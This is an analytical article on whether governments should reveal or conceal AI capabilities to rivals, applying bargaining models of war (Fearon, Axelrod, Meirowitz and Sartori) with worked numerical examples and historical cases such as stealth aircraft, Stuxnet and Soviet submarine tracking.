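# Disclosure of AI capabilities between governments

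## What it means for a state to disclose an AI capability

A government discloses an AI capability when it lets another government learn what its AI systems can do, whether through a statement, a demonstration, actual use or an inspection. Strategists have long argued over when to show a new weapon and when to hide it. AI makes this decision harder because a government may have to make it before anyone, including its own experts, knows how powerful the new system is.

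Suppose a laboratory trains an AI system that breaks into computer networks far better than any earlier system. The government has five options. It can conceal the system, announce it in a speech or a private message to a rival, demonstrate it on a harmless target where the rival can see, use it against the rival, or open it to inspection by the rival's experts or a third party both sides trust. If the government uses the system, the rival learns about it from the damage, provided it notices the damage and works out who caused it. An inspection gives the rival much better evidence than a speech does, but also a much better chance to copy the system or prepare against it. Governments can also combine these options. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, a study of American military secrets such as the F-117 and B-2 aircraft, breaks the decision into what to reveal, how and when to reveal it, what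 to conceal, and for how long.

### How hidden strength can lead to war

Much of the later argument rests on one account of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when both know beforehand that war will destroy lives and wealth. However a war ends, they could have agreed to the same outcome at the start and kept everything the fighting consumed. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they failed to find a settlement that would have left both better off, not just that each side expected to gain from fighting.

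Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side bears costs of 10. If A would win with probability 0.5, it expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from war, and so does B. A will therefore refuse any settlement that gives it less than 40, and B will refuse any that gives A more than 60. The bargaining range is the set of settlements between these limits, all of which both states prefer to war. More generally, if *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the total cost of fighting. The result assumes that the states do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize, if necessary with side payments. Fearon considers both assumptions mild.

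Now suppose A gains an AI capability that raises its chance of winning to 0.8. War is then worth 70 to A and 10 to B, and the range of shares for A that both prefer to war moves to 70–90. If B knows about the capability, it concedes more and they avoid war. But if B still believes that A's chance is 0.5, it expects 40 from fighting and will concede at most 60, while A expects 70 from fighting. They can't agree on a settlement, even though one giving A 80 would leave each of them 10 better off than war.

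The problem in this example is private information, which is something relevant to a bargain that one side knows and the other does not. A smaller secret would still have left room for a deal. If the capability had raised A's chance of winning only to 0.65, A would have demanded at least 55 and B would still have conceded up to 60. The range of acceptable deals disappears only when the two sides' estimates differ by more than the combined costs of war, which are 0.2 in this example. So states that face a very costly war, as nuclear powers do, can keep larger secrets than other states and still have a deal that both sides would accept.

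### Why A's word is not enough

A would like to tell B about the capability and collect its 70 or more. But if B believed such announcements, a weak A, whose chance was still 0.5, would make the same announcement and collect the same 70. B knows this, so B learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon shows this more generally in a model where sending a message does not itself affect either side's payoff. Except in cases where the listener picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever the speaker says, and the risk of war does not change. States that meet often enough in similar disputes may escape this problem by building a reputation for honesty.

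Otherwise, a state needs a costly signal to be believed, meaning an act that a state with different strength or intentions would not think worthwhile. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making promises that voters at home would punish a leader for breaking. Some of these acts are dangerous. Mobilisation, for example, is convincing because it can start a war, a risk that deters bluffers.

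Disclosing military strength can also reduce it, as Fearon illustrates with the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japanese officers had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than the Russians had about theirs, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army, which had seen little fighting. Most historians think that Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances of winning. Fearon thought this trade-off could plausibly cause war, but he acknowledged in 1995 that nobody had worked out the theory.

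When a capability can be proved, silence about it can become informative. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a toy game in which an attacker faces a defender who may be strong or weak, and an AI system that knows which can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI does best to reveal this, because the attacker then stays away. The attacker can therefore read silence as weakness. Silence is more ambiguous in practice, since a strong state may hide its strength for the same reason Japan did. Still, the game suggests that a reliable way to check claims about AI would put pressure on any government that declined to use it. More capable AI would not necessarily solve the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that bargaining of this sort fails because of the parties' incentives, which more capable negotiators would still have.

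### Why a well-informed rival may still fight

Fearon's second cause of war is a commitment problem, which is a state's inability to bind itself not to exploit greater power later. This problem remains even when both sides know everything. Suppose the prize of 100 comes up for division every year for five years, and a war would settle all the remaining years at a one-time cost of 10 to each side. Both governments know that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.8 after the first year.

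If B fights at once, it expects half of 500, minus 10, or 240. If B waits, A can give it at most 100 in the first year. After that, A will concede only what B could expect from a war fought then, which is a fifth of 400, minus 10, or 70. Waiting brings B at most 170, so B attacks. An even split every year would have given each side 250, which is more than either expects from the war. A would promise that split today, but from the second year on it would gain by breaking the promise.

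In Fearon's own model, which has infinitely many rounds, B attacks whenever δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. B fears the peace terms that A could demand once it is stronger, even if it expects no attack from A. This is the reasoning behind preventive action, which is the use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

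Disclosure can therefore make war either less or more likely. If A proves that it already has a capability, this can restore a deal that ignorance had blocked. If A proves that it will have one next year, B learns how much it is about to lose while it can still do something about it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's account to a race for superintelligence, finds both mechanisms in such a race and considers the commitment problem worse. Fearon's account should be used with caution to predict wars. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) objected that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war is close to chance.

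### How AI differs from a missile

Both examples assume that A is a government, that it controls what B hears, and that it knows its own chance of winning. These assumptions fit a missile programme fairly well but AI much less well.

Private firms build the most advanced AI systems and advertise them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic itself announced Claude Mythos Preview. A rival government can learn a good deal from product launches and published test results that no official chose to release, and it may treat the firms' claims as American claims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind mastered the board game Go. They treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The US government has also begun to buy from AI firms, through awards to Anthropic,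 Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

The same system also serves many purposes. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect the largest effects on the balance of power to come from general models that plan, reason and speed up science, and they say the distinction between these and specialised military systems is blurring. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, note that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's commercial secrets as well as its military ones.

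Inspectors can count missiles, but software, as Sarah Kreps writes in the same collection, can be copied, concealed or shown in part by its owner. An inspector who has examined one model cannot easily rule out a better one elsewhere. Miles Brundage also judges the leading companies far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their work. Announcing a capability may therefore mainly help a rival's spies find what to steal.

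Finally, people find out what an AI system can do after it is built, and sometimes long after. Pruet and colleagues observe that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when given enough computing power to reason for longer. None of the national security leaders they interviewed claimed they could predict how AI would change international security. So A's 0.8 may itself be a guess, and B may guess differently from the same facts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that two sides could enter a war in this way, each thinking its chances are good. Fearon set such disagreements aside because he thought fully rational states with the same information would agree. For AI, these disagreements look too important to leave out, and a government cannot resolve them by sharing what it knows.

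### The disputed prize

What a government might gain by being first is also disputed. One possible gain is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. In the example, A would then be almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing in the process. A would accept little less than the whole prize, and B could not expect to recover later.

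*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects arguments that a country could gain a decisive lead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that if AI systems rapidly improve one another, a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, compares the holder of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

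Fearon disagrees in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where he returns to the subject thirty years later. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy a nuclear arsenal in a single strike without having rehearsed it, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movement and computers disconnected from every network. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a system able to overwhelm today's rivals may not overwhelm a rival only slightly behind, and that this rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The doubters' technical argument seems stronger at present, though neither side can test its claim.

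States' beliefs about AI matter whether or not they are true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will keep an overwhelming lead. Patell and Guest say America's adversaries may be unsure of three things: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on the way to one, and whether it would use one to destroy them. Evidence about capability bears on the first two doubts but can do little about the third, which concerns intentions.

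### Three views of what to do

Advocates of secrecy argue that once B knows about the capability, it can patch its networks, disperse its forces or copy the system, and A's 0.8 may fall back towards 0.5. Concealment is useful even if it only delays B's response, which is one of the benefits Mahnken describes.

Those who favor revealing a capability for leverage reply that keeping it hidden gains nothing in negotiations, where B still offers 60 at most. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu identify crises in which states do better to reveal a capability, for instance when revealing it can replace military action. Disclosure for leverage is worthwhile only if enough of the advantage survives the rival's countermeasures.

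A third group wants governments to disclose capabilities to reassure one another. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before very advanced AI arrives, when governments must guess at one another's progress. In Kreps's view, observable signs of that progress, such as published evaluations and the scale of computing in use, would make miscalculation less likely. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed of the competition is itself a danger.

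The three views differ on matters of fact. Advocates of leverage assume that disclosure can win lasting concessions, but the record, beginning with the atomic bomb in 1945, is debatable. Advocates of reassurance assume that a race becomes safer when the competitors can see each other's capabilities, but it might become more frantic. All three groups make some assumption about whether a rival that learns of a powerful system will attack, speed up its own work or wait. They also tend to assume that the government holding the system knows how powerful it is. If A is to prove its claim, someone has to find a method of verification (a way to check a state's claim about its AI without relying on its word) that does not also give the rival the capability.

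## The case for keeping a new capability secret

Advocates of secrecy doubt that A's advantage in the earlier example, a 0.8 chance of winning, would last once B knew about the capability. B could build countermeasures, copy the capability, learn from A's success that it is possible, or attack before A finished building it.

### What a rival can do with the knowledge

A countermeasure is anything B does, after learning of a capability, that reduces its effect. A clandestine capability, unlike a tank, is one that loses its effect once the enemy knows of it. American methods of tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s were of this kind. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, report that after a spy ring exposed these methods, the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost. B may not need to know how a capability works to counter it. If B learns only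 that A has an AI system that is good at breaking into networks, it can disconnect its most important computers and search its own software for flaws.

B can also copy the capability. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and so cheaply acquires part of the stronger model's ability. US agencies alleged large-scale distillation in September 2026, and China denied the allegation. Distillation requires only the model's answers, which a company provides to anyone who buys access. A government can prevent distillation by keeping a model inside a closed facility, though spies may still steal the model itself.

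A rival that learns of a new capability knows it can be built, even if the rival obtains no technical details. Research programmes often fail, and governments hesitate to fund one that may lead nowhere. Another government's success removes much of that doubt. Similarly, *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) says that the discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, alerted the people responsible for American infrastructure to the real danger of attacks on industrial control systems, even though they had not been the target.

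Finally, B may act while A is still weak. In the five-year example, B attacked only because it knew that A was about to grow stronger. Secrecy can protect a programme during this dangerous period, as it did in South Africa, whose government admitted building nuclear weapons only after dismantling them.

An announcement can therefore harm the government that makes it even if B only half believes it. A vague speech does little to help B design a countermeasure, but it may be enough to make B start a crash programme or discuss preventive action.

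### When to spend a secret

A secret weapon is of little use in war if its owner never uses it, but using it risks exposing it. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, finds the same problem with double agents, broken codes and new weapons. A government has to decide when to risk the secret and when to save it for something more important. Anthony Cave Brown claimed, for example, that the British let the Germans bomb Coventry rather than risk exposing Ultra, the British programme that read German messages during the Second World War. Other historians whom Axelrod cites dispute this.

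Axelrod's solution is for the government to use the secret only if today's stakes exceed a certain threshold. The government knows today's stakes and roughly how often larger ones arise, but not when the next important occasion will come. Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game in which higher rolls pay more but waiting for them costs money. A player who accepts the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, but a player who holds out for a six loses $3 on average.

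This example uses the same reasoning but is not Axelrod's own. Suppose the stakes in each period are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, A can use its secret only once, and an unused secret survives to the next period with probability *q*. Let *V* be what the secret is worth to A before it sees the period's stakes. Waiting is worth *qV* to A, so A should use the secret only when the stakes exceed the threshold *T* = *qV*.

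To find *V*, note that the stakes exceed *T* with probability 1 − *T*/100, and that they then average (100 + *T*)/2. Otherwise A waits and keeps *qV*. So

*V* = (1 − *T*/100) × (100 + *T*)/2 + (*T*/100) × *qV*.

Replacing *qV* with *T* and solving gives *T* = 100 × (1 − √(1 − *q*²))/*q*. The threshold is about 63 if the secret survives each period with probability 0.9, and about 27 if that probability is 0.5. An advantage that is likely to be lost soon should therefore be used early, even on something fairly unimportant.

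Waiting also gains a government much less when its secret is more likely to be lost. A government that used its secret in the first period, whatever the stakes, would gain 50 on average. If the secret has a 0.9 chance of surviving each period, waiting for stakes above 63 raises the average to about 70. If the chance is 0.5, the best threshold raises it only to about 54. Even with the best threshold, A waits too long and loses the secret unused about one time in seven in both cases.

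The threshold also depends on how unequal the stakes are. Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes, and the secret again survives with probability 0.9 and works only once. If the six faces are worth 1 to 6, A should use the secret on a five or a six. If they are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, A should wait for the six. International politics looks more like the second die, since a single great-power war could matter more than decades of ordinary disputes. This favours keeping the capability secret, provided the secret lasts.

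If governments save their best surprises for the largest stakes, a rival's conduct over years of minor disputes is a poor guide to what it could do in a major one. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions of an opponent just when the stakes become large. Better observation may not help, and could even increase the potential for surprise and deception.

Axelrod acknowledges that the threshold rule has limits. In a broader class of models, the best policy may not be a threshold. Crises often build on one another, so a government may learn from today's stakes that tomorrow's will be higher. A government that fears a disaster more than it values an equally large gain would also need a different calculation from one based on averages.

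### Why cyber capabilities perish

A cyber weapon, unlike a missile, can become useless once the enemy examines it, because it usually depends on a particular flaw in the target's software. If the defender finds the attacker's code, it can identify and repair the flaw, and the software's maker can send the same repair to everyone else. The attacker may then lose access to many targets because it attacked one.

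Axelrod and Iliev adapt the 1979 model to this problem with two probabilities. Persistence (*P*) is the chance that a cyber capability will still work next period if its owner does not use it. Stealth (*S*) is the chance that it will still work if its owner does. If the owner values future gains as much as present ones, it should use the capability when the stakes exceed (*P* − *S*) × *V*, where *V* is the expected value of having a working capability next period. The difference *P* − *S* is the extra risk of losing the capability by using it, and if that risk is zero, the owner has no reason to wait.

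Stealth therefore makes a capability more valuable and favours using it sooner. In the example above, persistence (*P*) was 0.9 and stealth (*S*) was zero, which gave a threshold of 63. If the capability had a 45 per cent chance of surviving its own use, its value would rise from about 70 to about 115, and the threshold would fall to about 52. Persistence also raises the value but favours waiting. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's calculations with the ordinary die, stealth is half of persistence and a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today. With persistence of 0.1, the owner should use the capability whatever the stakes, while with persistence of 1 it should wait for a four or better.

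Supporters of secrecy cite evidence suggesting that an unused software flaw can stay secret for a long time. Over three years, other people rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Attacks through previously unknown flaws went on for 312 days on average. About 30 per cent of publicly known flaws were still unrepaired after a month, so exposure did not end the danger at once. These figures date from before AI systems could search for flaws on a large scale, so they probably overstate how long a flaw would stay secret today.

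Stuxnet fits the model fairly well. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, and repairing any one of them might have disabled it, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers made up for this with stealth. The worm sped up centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, and it kept the change from showing on the plant's control panel. It went undetected for 17 months, temporarily disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges, and delayed Iran's nuclear program by perhaps six months. The attackers had good reason to use it early, because a delay was worth most before Iran could build a bomb.

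Axelrod and Iliev contrast this with a case of economic pressure in which they think China acted too soon. In September 2010, China produced 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. While Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped its exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then began investing in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used up a lasting source of power on a small dispute. But China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, so they were too confident that it could not use this power again. Revealing a capability gives rivals a reason to build countermeasures, but they may be slow to build them.

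AI could make cyber capabilities lose their value sooner. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for software flaws, each flaw is more likely to be rediscovered, so whoever holds it should use it sooner and when less is at stake. They were writing about the growing market for such flaws, but an AI system that searches quickly would have the same effect. If two rivals both had such systems, each would see its stock of flaws losing value and would have less reason to wait before using them.

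If B discovers one intrusion and repairs one flaw, A's AI system may be able to find another flaw the next day. A then has less need to hide any single flaw than to keep B from learning how quickly A can find new ones.

### How long an AI lead lasts

An AI lead can end even if nobody discovers the secret, because rivals keep improving their own models. It can also end suddenly if one of them catches up and publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Every other government then gets the capability too.

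In the worked example, if each period is a month, a lead with a 0.9 chance of surviving each month lasts ten months on average, and one with a 0.5 chance lasts two. The table gives the threshold for leads of several lengths, assuming the secret works only once.

| Average length of the lead | Chance of surviving each month | Use the secret when stakes exceed | Average gain (50 if used at once) |
|---|---|---|---|
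| 2 months | 0.50 | 27 | 54 |
| 4 months | 0.75 | 45 | 60 |
| 6 months | 0.83 | 54 | 64 |
| 10 months | 0.90 | 63 | 70 |
| 24 months | 0.96 | 75 | 78 |

The case for saving an AI capability for a great crisis is much stronger if a government's lead over its rival lasts two years than if it lasts a few months. The lead is difficult to measure, though, because comparisons of published models cannot show how far ahead a concealed model is, or whether the rival is concealing one too.

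The table also assumes that a new occasion to use the secret arises every month, but in quiet times important occasions may come only once a year. A secret with a ten-month average life then survives to the next occasion with probability 0.28, and the threshold drops from 63 to about 14, which can turn the case for patience into a case for early disclosure. Axelrod makes a similar point in a note that credits William Harris. If a secret decays with time rather than with each event, a state that expects a long peace has reason to exploit it in peacetime, for example to influence its opponent's defence spending and arrangement of forces.

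Some uses of AI avoid this dilemma. A government that uses a model at home to analyse intelligence or design better weapons may leave nothing for a rival to find. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, stealth is then nearly equal to persistence, and the government should use the model straight away. A government can therefore use an AI system heavily while keeping it secret, and this may be the most attractive option if its lead is short.

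### Why states keep one another guessing

So far A has hidden a capability that it happened to have. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, ask where such secrets come from. In their models, two states begin with no private information, invest in military strength, and then bargain. If the bargaining fails, they go to war, and the outcome depends on what each has built. Meirowitz and Sartori show that the states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. They call doubt about a rival's strength that arises from both sides' choices strategic uncertainty.

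A simplified game, not one of theirs, shows how this can happen. A and B again dispute a prize of 100, and war costs each 10. A can secretly spend 15 on an AI capability that raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. B cannot see whether A has built it. B then makes one offer, and A accepts it or fights. The lowest offer A will accept is 40 without the capability and 70 with it.

Suppose first that B is certain A has not built the capability, and so offers 40. A would then do better by building it in secret and rejecting the offer, since it could expect 70 from war, or 55 after paying for the capability. A would therefore build, and B's certainty would be mistaken.

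Now suppose B is certain that A has built the capability, so B offers 70 to avoid a war. A would then do better to build nothing, because it would keep the 15 that building requires and still collect the 70, and B would again be mistaken.

The game therefore settles only when both A's choice and B's offer are unpredictable. If A builds with probability 0.6, B expects 30 whether it offers 40 or 70, so it is willing to do either. If B makes the two offers equally often, A expects 55 whether it builds or not. War breaks out when A has built the capability and B has offered 40, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Neither side has made an error. B knows the odds and still accepts a 30 per cent chance of war, because always offering 70 would give it no more.

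If A could prove that it had built the capability, and giving the proof did not weaken it, B would offer 70, as much as A expects from war, and there would be no war. But if the proof let B develop a countermeasure that cut A's chance of winning to 0.65, A could insist on only 55. A would rather stay silent and keep its expected 70, so the risk of war would remain. Strategic uncertainty is therefore hardest to remove when the capability depends on secrecy.

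States may keep a capability secret partly because they prefer to, and not only because strength is hard to prove. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, observes that soldiers and leaders have often found credible ways to reveal their capabilities without giving up much. In Lindsey's account, both strong and weak states gain from concealment, because an opponent that doesn't know what it faces may choose the wrong military strategy.

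These models are better as an explanation of why governments keep secrets than as a justification for doing so. In the game above, the chance to arm in secret raises A's expected gain from 40 to 55 but cuts B's from 60 to 30, so together they lose 15 to weapons and war. If B can also arm in secret, A may end up paying for a contest it would have preferred to avoid.

An outside body that settles disputes more peacefully might not solve the problem either. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) point out in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* that the danger of war helps discourage states from arming and starting disputes. An institution that reduces this danger may therefore encourage both.

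### A hidden capability deters nobody

The main objection to secrecy is that a capability can't deter B if B doesn't know about it, so B may start a war it would otherwise have avoided. In the earlier example, A could expect to do worse in such a war than in a settlement, even with its advantage intact.

The objection that a secret capability cannot deter is strongest when a state needs that capability to prevent an attack. It is weaker for a nuclear power, whose rivals already have good reason not to attack it. Such a state may gain little deterrence by revealing an AI system and may make the system much less effective in war. Advocates of secrecy can also point out that a government can reveal a capability later but cannot undo a disclosure. This matters especially for AI, because a government that does not yet know how powerful its system is may regret a hasty announcement. But the option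 to reveal later becomes less valuable as the government's lead shrinks, so a government with a two-month lead cannot wait long to learn more.

The objection also applies to Axelrod's timing model, which assumes that the size of the stakes does not depend on whether the government uses its secret. If a rival is more aggressive because it does not know about a capability, a government that saves that capability for a major crisis may help cause the crisis.

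## The case for revealing a capability to gain leverage

Advocates of leverage acknowledge that A weakens its AI capability by revealing it. They argue that A can often accept this loss, because B will make concessions to avoid a war it now expects to lose, and A then avoids the losses of fighting.

### How much of its advantage A can afford to lose

In the running example, A expects 70 from fighting with its hidden capability, but B does not know about the capability and will concede at most 60.

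Suppose instead that A proves it has the capability, and B responds with countermeasures that cut A's chance of winning to *q*. (In the timing example, *q* was the chance that a secret survives.) B now expects 100(1 − *q*) − 10 from war, so it will concede up to 100*q* + 10 to avoid one. If A can make a final offer that B must accept or fight over, A can collect this whole amount. Revealing then beats fighting when 100*q* + 10 > 70, or *q* > 0.6.

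The capability raised A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, so if countermeasures cut it to 0.6, A loses two-thirds of its advantage and still breaks even. It breaks even because a settlement saves the 20 that a war would destroy, and whoever makes the final offer keeps the whole saving. If B makes the final offer, A gets only 100*q* − 10, which is what it could expect from war after the countermeasures. A then gains nothing by revealing, which is why it preferred silence in the arming game, where B made the offer.

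The table shows what A gets by revealing the capability. If it stays silent and fights, it expects 70.

| A's chance of winning after disclosure (*q*) | A makes the final offer | The sides share the saving equally | B makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Governments rarely get to make the final offer in a negotiation, so 0.6 is the threshold most favourable to disclosure. If the sides split the saving equally, *q* has to exceed 0.7.

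A also has to convince B, because a hint can leave a government worse off than either proof or silence would. B may take precautions against a capability it only half believes in. Suppose A makes a vague announcement. B raises its estimate of A's chance of winning only to 0.55, but it patches its networks anyway, which cuts A's real chance to 0.65. B will concede at most 65, and war is now worth only 55 to A, so A accepts the 65. That is less than A expected from silence, even though 0.65 is above the threshold.

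Even if B is convinced, it may go back on its concession once its countermeasures are ready. Disclosure is therefore better for winning something B cannot easily take back, such as territory, than for winning a promise of restraint.

### Which capabilities to reveal

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states in a long peacetime competition have more reason to reveal clandestine capabilities than most scholars had thought. They expect a government to be more likely to reveal a capability if the government has, or could develop, another way to do the same job, and if it doubts that the adversary could counter the capability.

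Green and Long's 2017 essay describes two American decisions from the early 1980s, one to conceal a capability and one to reveal one. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING, meant to interfere with Soviet military command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Washington kept it secret because it might have given a very large advantage in a war, and Soviet engineers could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration exposed Moscow's lies about the airliner by revealing that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic. The ability to intercept this traffic was useful but hardly unique. To protect it, the Soviet Union would have needed expensive new procedures and encryption, which its air-defence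 forces were likely to resist.

Both considerations fit into the running example. Suppose that after disclosure B counters the capability completely with probability *r*, and that A can then replace it with probability *m*. A's average chance of winning becomes

*q* = 0.8 − 0.3 × *r* × (1 − *m*).

If A has no replacement for the capability, A is better off revealing it as long as B's chance of countering it is below two-thirds. If A has a 50% chance of finding a replacement, A is better off revealing the original even when B is certain to counter it, because *q* is then 0.65. These results again assume that A makes the final offer.

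A government can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, a generally favourable review of *Conceal or Reveal?*. A navy could prove that it can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing its missile's technical details. The United States apparently did something similar with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. Green and Long report that the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked while feeding Soviet spies misleading information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

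Secrecy also has drawbacks, which strengthen the case for disclosure. In the 1860s France developed the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun, so secretly that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. The gun made little difference in the war with Prussia, as Mahnken notes. Officials who do not know about a capability also cannot plan around it or bargain with it. Green and Long describe classified war games whose organisers tell the players only to trust that certain secret weapons exist and will work. If poor training cut A's hidden chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.75, fighting would be worth 65 to A, and the threshold for revealing would fall from 0.6 to 0.55.

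### What the submarine record supports

*Conceal or Reveal?* tests its argument on American efforts to hunt Soviet missile submarines and finds both predictions confirmed. The United States hid its tracking methods in the 1960s but later became much more open about wanting to hunt these submarines. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985*, a 1986 memorandum from CNA, a research centre that advises the US Navy, concluded that a reasonable analyst would infer from official statements since 1970 that the submarines were targets. Under its Maritime Strategy in the 1980s, the navy explicitly targeted them and held aggressive exercises in seas near the Soviet Union. Ford and Rosenberg write in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* that the aim was to pressure the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war.

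The threat was real. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* finds that American intelligence became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts had believed possible. Moscow also changed its behaviour in a way that helped the United States. Its longer-range missiles allowed its submarines to spread across the oceans, but it kept them in "bastions" close to home, where ships and aircraft could protect them. Holmes attributes this partly to better Western submarine-hunting methods. According to CNA's *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight*, the Pentagon had expected Soviet submarines to attack shipping in a war, but Moscow meant to devote its navy to guarding the bastions.

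This result is harder to credit to disclosure. American planners wrote the Maritime Strategy partly in response to the bastions, so it cannot have driven the submarines into them. Earlier official statements may have contributed, but so may the spy ring that exposed the tracking. According to the CNA memorandum, Soviet leaders may have expected the Americans to hunt their submarines anyway, since they would have done the same. The case is therefore better evidence about when governments choose to signal than about what they gain from it.

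In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog, Green and Long (2020) debate a further danger, the spread of a technology to other states (technological diffusion). Allison and Herzog raised it in response to Green and Long. If B copies A's capability, B can use it against A and others, whereas a countermeasure only removes A's advantage.

Diffusion can cancel the gain from disclosure in the running example. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and A makes the final offer, so revealing brings A 80 instead of 70. A second dispute of the same size follows. B learns enough to build the same countermeasures whether A reveals or fights, so A's chance in the second dispute is 0.7 unless B has copied the capability. A copy lowers that chance to 0.5, and A gets 20 less. If revealing raises the probability of a copy by more than 50 percentage points compared with fighting, A loses more in the second dispute than it gained in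 the first. If A has disputes with several states that could obtain the copy, a much smaller increase is enough to cancel the gain.

### Provoking a rival to spend

According to Mahnken, a government may reveal a capability not only to deter a rival but also to make it waste money on countermeasures. Mahnken describes competition as a sequence of three moves, in which one government acts, its rival responds, and the first exploits the response. High-speed, high-altitude American aircraft such as the XB-70 led the Soviet Union to build the expensive MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and the Soviet weapons were poorly suited for use against the low-flying bombers it used instead.

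Mahnken says a government should consider how much its rival cares about the capability, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, and how quickly and at what cost the rival could counter it. The government should also consider its own next step, since it has less to lose by showing its present weapon if a better one is almost ready.

Stealth met these tests well. The Soviet Union spent about 15 per cent of its military budget on air defences, and most of those defences relied on radar. American officials wanted stealth aircraft to force Moscow to modernise them, which would leave it less money for offensive weapons. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, announced the technology in 1980. The Pentagon unveiled the F-117 attack aircraft in November 1988, five years after it entered service, and displayed the B-2 bomber twelve days later.

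American leaders also knew a good deal about how fast the Soviet Union could respond. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. In 1985 American intelligence judged that stealth aircraft would be able to penetrate Soviet defences for at least another decade. In the running example, American leaders had good reason to think that *q* would stay high.

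After the F-117 entered service in 1983, the Soviet military increased its air-defence budget by 8 per cent a year. Press leaks and Brown's announcement may have contributed more to this increase than the later unveiling did. Moscow had also spent heavily on air defence for decades and might have spent some of the money anyway. Domestic politics also influenced the timing of the disclosures. Brown's announcement helped the Carter administration answer critics of its decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, and the Reagan administration put off the unveiling until after the 1988 election.

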